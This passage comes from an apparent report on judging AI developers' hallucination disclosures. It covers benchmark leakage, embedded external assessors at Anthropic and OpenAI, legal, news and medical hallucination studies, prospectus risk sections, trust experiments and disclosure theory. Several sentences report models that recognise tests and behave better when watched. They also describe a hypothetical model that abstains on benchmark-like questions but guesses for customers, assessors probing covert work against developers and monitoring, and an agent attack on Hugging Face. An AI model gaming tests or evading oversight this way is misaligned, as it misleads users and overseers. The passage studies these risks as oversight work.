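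Neither figure rules out memorisation by an individual model. If one model had gained 15 points by memorising the public answers, the average over 86 models would have moved by less than 0.2 points. The correlation might not reveal it either, because if the models' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave individual models typically about four points off the line. A rater therefore needs the gap for the particular model.

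The comparison also covers only models that were available when version 1.1 came out in October 2026. It gives a baseline for later models, but can't show whether their developers have trained on the public questions. It can't detect a leak of both the public and private questions either. To test a closed model, a tester normally sends the private questions to the developer's servers, and a developer that kept them could train on those too.

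MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind that deals with this last problem. AVERI is an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI. Google's researchers write that the company cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests, but it would work equally well for a private set of factual questions.

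Some models recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would for a customer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing the final model shortly before release isn't enough. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, adds that some serious risks arise earlier, while the company is using a model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident.

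It is less clear whether recognising a test affects hallucination rates, but it easily could. A model trained to do well on benchmarks that penalise guessing might learn to abstain when a question looks like a benchmark item but keep guessing when a customer asks something in ordinary language. Public and private benchmark questions look alike, so comparing the model's scores on them would not expose this.

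### Outside assessors in autumn 2026

In September 2026, after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access".

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

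METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely stated its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those in its October announcement. A rater should therefore take the redaction terms from each report, not from the programme's launch announcement.

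Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have agreed with METR and have to rely on its judgement and independence. METR's record is reassuring. It criticised the February report, and it says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. METR relies on donations and had about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026, so it might lose its access if it quarrelled with Anthropic, but it would not go bankrupt.

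OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for all four.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
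|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring | Its own findings, without confidential information |
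| Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model, so the public report would leave out even the worst problem if it turned up there. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

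OpenAI can also ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers, but it would be hard to justify for an inaccurate hallucination rate, because customers would keep relying on the figure in the meantime.

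Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for its computing, provides devices and desks, and has to approve the staff. Goodfire looks less like an independent check. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI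 replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism is fair, but the programme still gives access to training records and unreleased models that ordinary testers can't reach.

None of the published plans at OpenAI covers hallucination rates, and METR's work at Anthropic concerns the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. Transluce's review of deception tests comes closest, but deception means knowingly telling falsehoods, and most hallucinations are mistakes. The omission follows from how OpenAI has defined the exercise, since *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evidence about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Admitting assessors therefore makes a developer's safety claims more credible, but it gives readers no further reason to trust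 the developer's hallucination figures.

MINT Lab reports that from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These audits may not test hallucination rates, because an auditor checking compliance with a safety law would have little reason to count wrong answers to everyday questions.

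### Testing products in use

Researchers provide better evidence on factual reliability when they test finished products on the kind of work customers use them for and have experts check the results.

*Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford (released in 2024, published in a journal in 2025), tested developers' claims about legal research software. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers put 202 questions to its Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without a legal database. Some questions had false premises, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority. People marked the answers, counting one as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

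Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17 per cent of their answers, compared with 33 per cent for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool and 43 per cent for GPT-4. The legal databases evidently helped, though with 202 questions each figure has a margin of error of five to seven points. LexisNexis's slogan might have been literally true, because a link can lead to a real case that the answer misdescribes.

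The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only over those that got a full answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same headline rate, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65 per cent of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI managed only about 20 per cent and gave an incomplete answer or none to most of the rest. About one in five of the full answers from Lexis+ AI was therefore a hallucination, compared with nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

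These products ran on models from early 2024, and their makers have updated them since. The percentages are now too old to use for choosing a legal tool, but a law firm could still apply the method with its own questions before signing a contract.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger study of news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that May and June, and marked about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. That figure covers more than hallucinations, since it could include a correct answer with a misleading citation. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31 per cent of answers. Major inaccuracies, which are closer to hallucinations, affected 20 per cent.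 Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. All four companies have since moved to newer models, so the figure shouldn't count against Gemini 4. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible, which few people do. They also had an interest in the result because they compete with the assistants for audiences. That is a reason to look at the criteria and sample answers, but not to dismiss a study that involved so many separate newsrooms.

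A 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the preprint's main results. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across seven hospitals. They built an automatic detector that split each summary into small factual claims, and used 35 summaries to develop and validate it. In the other 671, it flagged 11.79 per cent of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary.

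The validation covered only 295 claims from five summaries. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95 per cent of them, disagreeing on nine. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9 per cent, and if they were all missed errors, nearer 15. Even 9 per cent is far too high for a doctor to rely on a summary without checking it. But the rate doesn't measure how many of the errors could harm a patient, so it can't be compared with the "severe" hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies advertised.

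On average, the tool drew on only 5.8 per cent of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, and a good summary may need only a few of them, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking. A hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the tool omitted anything important, however. The tool's inconsistency is harder to excuse. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9 per cent had the same meaning as before, so two doctors could get materially different accounts of one patient. These results apply to Epic's product. Another company using the same language model might select the notes better, so a rater shouldn't apply the product's hallucination rate to the model's developer.

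All three studies tested models at a single point in time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a benchmark that should stay current for longer. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it asks leading models the same questions every day and will mark the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Daily testing could reveal that a model had got worse after an unannounced update. Full Fact scheduled its first report for mid-October 2026 and intends to publish the results in full. If the questions are also public and stay the same for long, developers could train on them, so the benchmark would benefit from a private set of questions like the one in AA-Omniscience.

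### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus with a section on risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a materially false statement or omission in this filing, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. In an offering worth billions, the potential damages are far larger than the penalties in state transparency laws. Lawyers therefore check every sentence of the filing, a level of review that most model cards don't receive.

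Anthropic filed the third amended version of its registration statement on 17 November 2026. In *This Week In AI Docs*, Brittney Ball (2026) chose six risks from the filing that would matter to users, parents or business customers, and looked for the same facts on Anthropic's public pages. For each risk, she gave two points if the page users land on included the specific fact, one if that page had a weaker version or the fact appeared only on a research page, and none if she found the fact only in the filing. Anthropic scored 6 out of 12.

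The risk of hallucination got full marks because Anthropic explains it on its help page and tells users to check important advice. Anthropic was less forthcoming about its checks for under-18s. On the help page, it describes safety systems that detect children, but in the prospectus it also discloses that those systems have let minors through. A parent who read only the help page would reasonably have concluded that the checks worked. Ball selected the six risks herself, so the score doesn't measure the whole filing, but readers can easily verify the individual comparisons.

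Most of a risk section is much less informative than that sentence about minors. Companies can be punished for omitting risks, so they list almost everything that could go wrong, and a general warning that models may produce false statements doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Admissions that something has already happened are more valuable. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing privacy failures as only a possibility after it had discovered one in its Google+ network. Companies therefore have good reason to write "has happened" when it is true, and a rater should look for those passages first and compare them with the model card.

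The liability protects only people who buy the shares, so a patient who acts on a false answer has no claim. A company also has to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor, which might not include a doubling of its hallucination rate. But the filings have an advantage over system cards, because the Securities and Exchange Commission keeps every version in its public database. If Anthropic rewrote a passage of its prospectus, as it did with one in the Fable 5 card, readers could still look up the original.

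## How disclosures change people's trust

Few people who read a developer's claim see the outside evidence for or against it, so they react to the claim itself or to how a product presents it. Researchers have measured these reactions in experiments, looking for overreliance, in which a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI system, and underreliance, in which a person rejects a right one. Most of the disclosures they tested had little effect on how much people trusted a system. The disclosures that best helped people tell right answers from wrong ones usually made the answers easier to check.

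### Accuracy figures and stated confidence

The largest of these experiments, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), recruited 5,151 American adults who use generative AI. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. Many screenshots also indicated that the chatbot had high or low confidence in its answer. The researchers set this indicator regardless of whether the answer was right.

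On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers arbitrarily labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The gap is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but whether an answer was correct made no more difference. The same participants rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right. After that, trust depended almost entirely on correctness. It differed by nearly two standard deviations between right and wrong answers, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. This is reassuring only for users who learn whether the answers they get are right. A customer who chooses a model because of a published accuracy figure may not discover for months that the figure was misleading.

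Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, and others as the proportion of the answer that is right. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Models can also express doubt in words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models had assigned internally to the same answers were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so the models had useful information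 about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, but their own answers were no better. The researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not test a chatbot that worked this way. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

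Earlier experiments tested simpler systems that only made predictions. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) studied people trying to detect deceptive reviews with a program's help. People trusted the program more when they saw an accuracy figure, even one of 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. In 2019 Ming Yin and colleagues had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed for themselves affected their trust, and the observed accuracy could change how much the stated figure mattered. A buyer can observe a model's accuracy by running a trial before signing a contract, but not by reading its model card.

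### Warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

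This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title implies. The students rarely followed the advice, so the warning had little overreliance to reduce. The cases also supported both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was not clearly a mistake. And the result is imprecise, since the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners that warned it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings were still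 about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who did not see them.

The warnings may have had an effect on behaviour that the experiment was too small to detect. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about, and their results for how right people felt don't rule out a reduction of 0.2. The finding may also not apply to hallucinations, since people may find it easier to doubt a date or a dose than praise. But the experiment shows that a warning can lower trust without making people much less likely to follow bad advice, so a survey of trust can't establish that a warning works.

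Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. It contrasts these with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A model card that names the subjects on which the model is unreliable is therefore more useful than one that says only that all language models can hallucinate, and a rater has reason to score the two differently.

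Seeing a hallucination doesn't always make people trust LLMs less. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that such experiences had not changed their trust, and 31 per cent reported a significant loss. Some of those who reported a loss had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one.

### Explanations and sources

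An explanation could persuade people to accept more right answers or help them reject wrong ones. Two recent experiments measured both effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions on little-known facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

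Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that people could follow but probably couldn't solve. They gave high school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and paid them 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Again, half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

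| Study | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.2 |
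| Palod and colleagues | Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

The last column measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It starts below zero in Kim and colleagues' study because they chose questions most people get wrong, so wrong answers looked more plausible than right ones.

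In one experiment, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. People also felt more confident with an explanation, even when they had accepted a wrong answer.

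In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full chain of thought increased their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the summary's claim that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The summary also describes the two-sided explanation as the only kind that improved people's ability to tell right from wrong, but the full chain of thought improved it equally. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so gaps of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, including the apparent drop in wrong answers accepted with the two-sided explanation. Presenting both sides is sensible, but it needs a larger test.

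The participants were poor judges of the explanations' value. They rated the argument that the answer was right as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They rated the actual chain of thought as the least helpful. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) similarly found that people reported the same average trust in a text classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time, whether its explanations matched its real workings closely or poorly.

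Two earlier papers seem to disagree about whether explanations make people rely too much on AI. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who used AI recommendations to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance exam. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with AI advice and found that explanations could reduce overreliance.

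The difference is probably due to how much effort checking takes. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can quickly see whether it runs through a wall. An argument about a law exam question is harder to check, because judging it takes nearly as much thought as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much people earned for a correct answer, and found that all three affected overreliance. People seem to check when checking is easy and worth their while, and otherwise to treat the presence of an explanation as a reason for trust.

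Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could catch this mistake with rough division, and people did better with the contradictory explanations than with the consistent ones. Sources also make checking easier, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. If clicking alone explained the ten-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers, people who clicked would have to be about 36 points less likely to accept one.

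Explanations that merely persuade can still be useful if the model is usually right. If a model were right 95 per cent of the time and people accepted its answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured, people would get 65 per cent of questions right with the bare answer, 71 per cent with sources and 75 per cent with an explanation. The explanations would help because they lead people to accept more answers from an accurate model. With a model that was right only 20 per cent of the time, people would do slightly worse with the same explanations than with none. A rater who has already credited the developer for an accurate model shouldn't credit it again because explanations persuade people to use it.

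Medical experiments suggest that bad explanations can do more harm than good ones do good. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

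Physicians trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Those who got advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because good advice raised scores.

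### Model cards

There is much less evidence about the effects of model cards than about those of explanations. In 2022 Anamaria Crisan and colleagues studied an interactive model card, which let analysts explore a model's behaviour, not just read about it. Zhang and colleagues say the interactive version helps users understand that behaviour better. This is consistent with the maze result, because checking a model on a few examples takes little effort. But the 2022 study mostly gathered people's impressions and didn't measure whether they then chose better models.

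In their audit of model cards, Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding a card was moderately associated with more weekly downloads, though the models had not changed. Some people may have learned from the new card that a model suited their purpose, which would be a good reason to download it. Others may have taken a well-documented page as a sign of quality. Download counts don't separate these two reasons, so a developer that cites rising use after publishing better documentation has shown only that documentation attracts users.

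These studies also don't show how a hospital's purchasing team reacts to a 200-page system card. The team can ask the developer questions and run its own trial, so it may be harder to sway than a member of the public. But it may also be too busy to read beyond the summary.

### Seals and labels

Certification labels are meant for people who will never read a model card. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. The adviser was a human, an AI with no assurance, an AI certified by a well-known German testing body, or an AI with a mathematical proof that it would follow the client's preferences. Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in the AI, which averaged 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof.

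The proof made people feel that they understood the adviser better, although few could have followed it. People also gave the proven adviser more of the imaginary money, about €56,000 on average compared with €52,000 for the AI with no assurance, but the difference could be due to chance. The wording may have weakened the labels' effect, because participants read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The investment's result affected trust far more. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations depending on whether people read that the investment had made or lost money, even though the text partly attributed the result to the market.

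Other experiments have found that labels do raise trust. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. The labels eased worries about privacy more readily than those about performance. Pfeuffer put traffic-light labels on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. People trusted the better-rated products more and valued them at a higher price.

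The type of label may account for some of the disagreement. A traffic-light label ranks products, so a shopper can see which is worse, whereas a seal gives no information about products that lack one. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, but that people who trusted the issuer did trust the AI system more. Participants most wanted a seal for formal verification, which was also the kind they understood least.

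Honest disclosure can lower trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labelling AI content in social media, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in others who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also cites a study of news articles with detailed notes on how journalists had used AI. Readers said they preferred the detail, and they checked sources more often, but they reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe. A developer that publishes an unflattering hallucination rate may lose customers to one that publishes nothing. That risk is a reason for raters to give some credit for candour.

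### From experiments to real use

Most of these participants were members of the public who made hypothetical choices in a single short session for a small payment. They couldn't learn how a model tends to behave over months of work, and a mistake had little or no consequence for them. In several experiments, half of the answers were wrong, far more than most users of a current model would see on everyday questions. People who see an error only once in 50 answers may check less than the participants did.

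Records of real conversations fill part of this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7 per cent of these. The chatbots appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9 per cent of these answers, but only 1.33 per cent contained a written-out web address. Some links that users saw may be missing from the saved records, but many answers probably still appealed to a source without giving the reader a way to check it.

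These records can't show whether a user looked something up elsewhere. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7 per cent said they checked answers some but not all of the time, mostly by searching online. The two results are compatible, because someone who checks only one answer in ten would be counted in the 94.7 per cent. Biswas and Lin found that users tended to question and dispute answers more when chatbots expressed doubt, but people may ask harder questions in those conversations, so the doubt may not have caused the checking.

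### What a rater should credit

Customers' reports that they trust a product more since its developer added citations or explanations are evidence of their trust, not of the product's trustworthiness. Credible evidence would come from a trial of the current product that counts how many right and wrong answers people accept with and without the citations or explanations. The trial would show that the disclosure helps if people accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. If they accepted more of both, it would show only that the disclosure makes the product's answers more persuasive.

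Presentation can influence raters as it does other readers, and the physicians' trial suggests that expertise won't fully protect them. As a simple precaution, one rater can copy the test results and their denominators into a table before reading the developer's commentary. A second rater can then score the table without seeing the company's name or prose. If their scores differ widely, the presentation may have influenced the first rater.

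A published trust rating is itself a label, and Pfeuffer's results suggest that some people will pay more for a product with a green label whether or not the rater was right. Few will read the reasoning behind the rating. Linking each score to the test or passage that supports it at least makes it easy to check for those who want to.

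## Turning disclosures into a trust rating

A rater has to decide whether a developer should earn points just for publishing a model card. The economics of disclosure suggests giving no points for the card itself and instead marking down developers that don't publish one. Developers with good results have a reason to publish them, so readers can treat silence as a sign of bad results.

### Why silence can be bad news

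*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can't lie, but can leave the box unlabelled or give a minimum. If the label says "at least six apples", a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, who has the strongest reason to mislead buyers.

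The same reasoning works for hallucination rates. Suppose five developers know that their models answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of questions wrongly. Readers assume the average, 30 per cent, for any developer that publishes nothing, so the developers at 10 and 20 publish because their rates are lower. Readers then assume 40 per cent, the average of the remaining three, so the developer at 30 publishes too. The average of the last two is 45, so the developer at 40 publishes. Only the developer at 50 has not published, and readers can work out its rate from that.

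*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but not misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

These results require statements that are true and easy to check after the sale, conditions that model cards only partly meet. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers, which is too vague to check. A claim of "markedly improved" hallucination is closer to the doctor's. When buyers can't check quality, Grossman argues, a warranty against a visible failure can replace the missing information. A developer that promised a refund for every invented citation would give a rater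 better evidence than a paragraph about accuracy. But Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product. A language model's errors also depend on what customers ask, so a developer might reasonably refuse to offer a full warranty.

Buyers also have to notice that something is missing. They can see when a model card has no hallucination rate, but they can't tell from the card that a developer ran ten tests and reported only the three best.

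Finally, the developer must have the information and be able to release it without doing much harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, but that publishing it can harm privacy, security and trade secrets, among other interests. A rater can apply this test to each omission. OpenAI reported a claim-level hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 Instant but not for GPT-5.6. It evidently can measure the rate, and publishing it would reveal no trade secret, so scepticism is reasonable. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many parameters its models have, but that omission is different because competitors could use the figure and it wouldn't show customers how often the models are wrong.

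People are less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders with private information chose whether to reveal it to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. They decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that chooses a model once a year gets little such feedback. A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence", and a rating can do this by showing what a developer has not disclosed and what the omission probably means.

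### Why a card can mean little

The signal is weaker when the law compels everyone to publish. Any frontier developer that releases a new model in California has to produce some kind of report, whether or not its results are good, but it can still choose how to write the report. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report truthfully but let them decide how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated report more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading it. In the working paper, Jin, Luca and Martin concluded that receivers knew what the senders were doing but overestimated their own ability to see through it. The published version also allows that some receivers were naive. A rater shouldn't give points for length, though a long card isn't necessarily an attempt to hide something.

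Developers can also write a card to fit the scoring criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on their promises to the US government, notes that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that Wan and colleagues scored all came in the middle of the Stanford index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. The California report cites scholars who call the pursuit of transparency without real improvement "transparency washing", but argues that information in public view is much more likely to lead to accountability, because governments, journalists and researchers can act on it. This is a good reason to want cards published, even though a particular card may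 be poor.

Developers can also have innocent reasons for not disclosing something. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that when many mediocre senders have the same good news, the worst of them has the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can look bad. They tested this by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. Similarly, a leading developer might leave out a benchmark that nearly every model passes, and a rater should not count this as concealment.

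Silence about dangers is harder to interpret. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a danger in its own model. A public warning lets other people protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But advanced projects produce more such findings, so a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. An advanced laboratory has a bigger lead to lose, so it withholds warnings more often than a less advanced one.

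In Ding's model, the chance that a laboratory with such evidence issues a warning is

(b − K × x) ÷ C

Here b is the laboratory's benefit from warning, K is its loss if the rival speeds up, x is the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up, and C is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Suppose b is 1, C is 4, and K is 2 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for a less advanced one. If x is 25 per cent, the advanced laboratory warns 12.5 per cent of the time and the less advanced one warns 18.75 per cent of the time.

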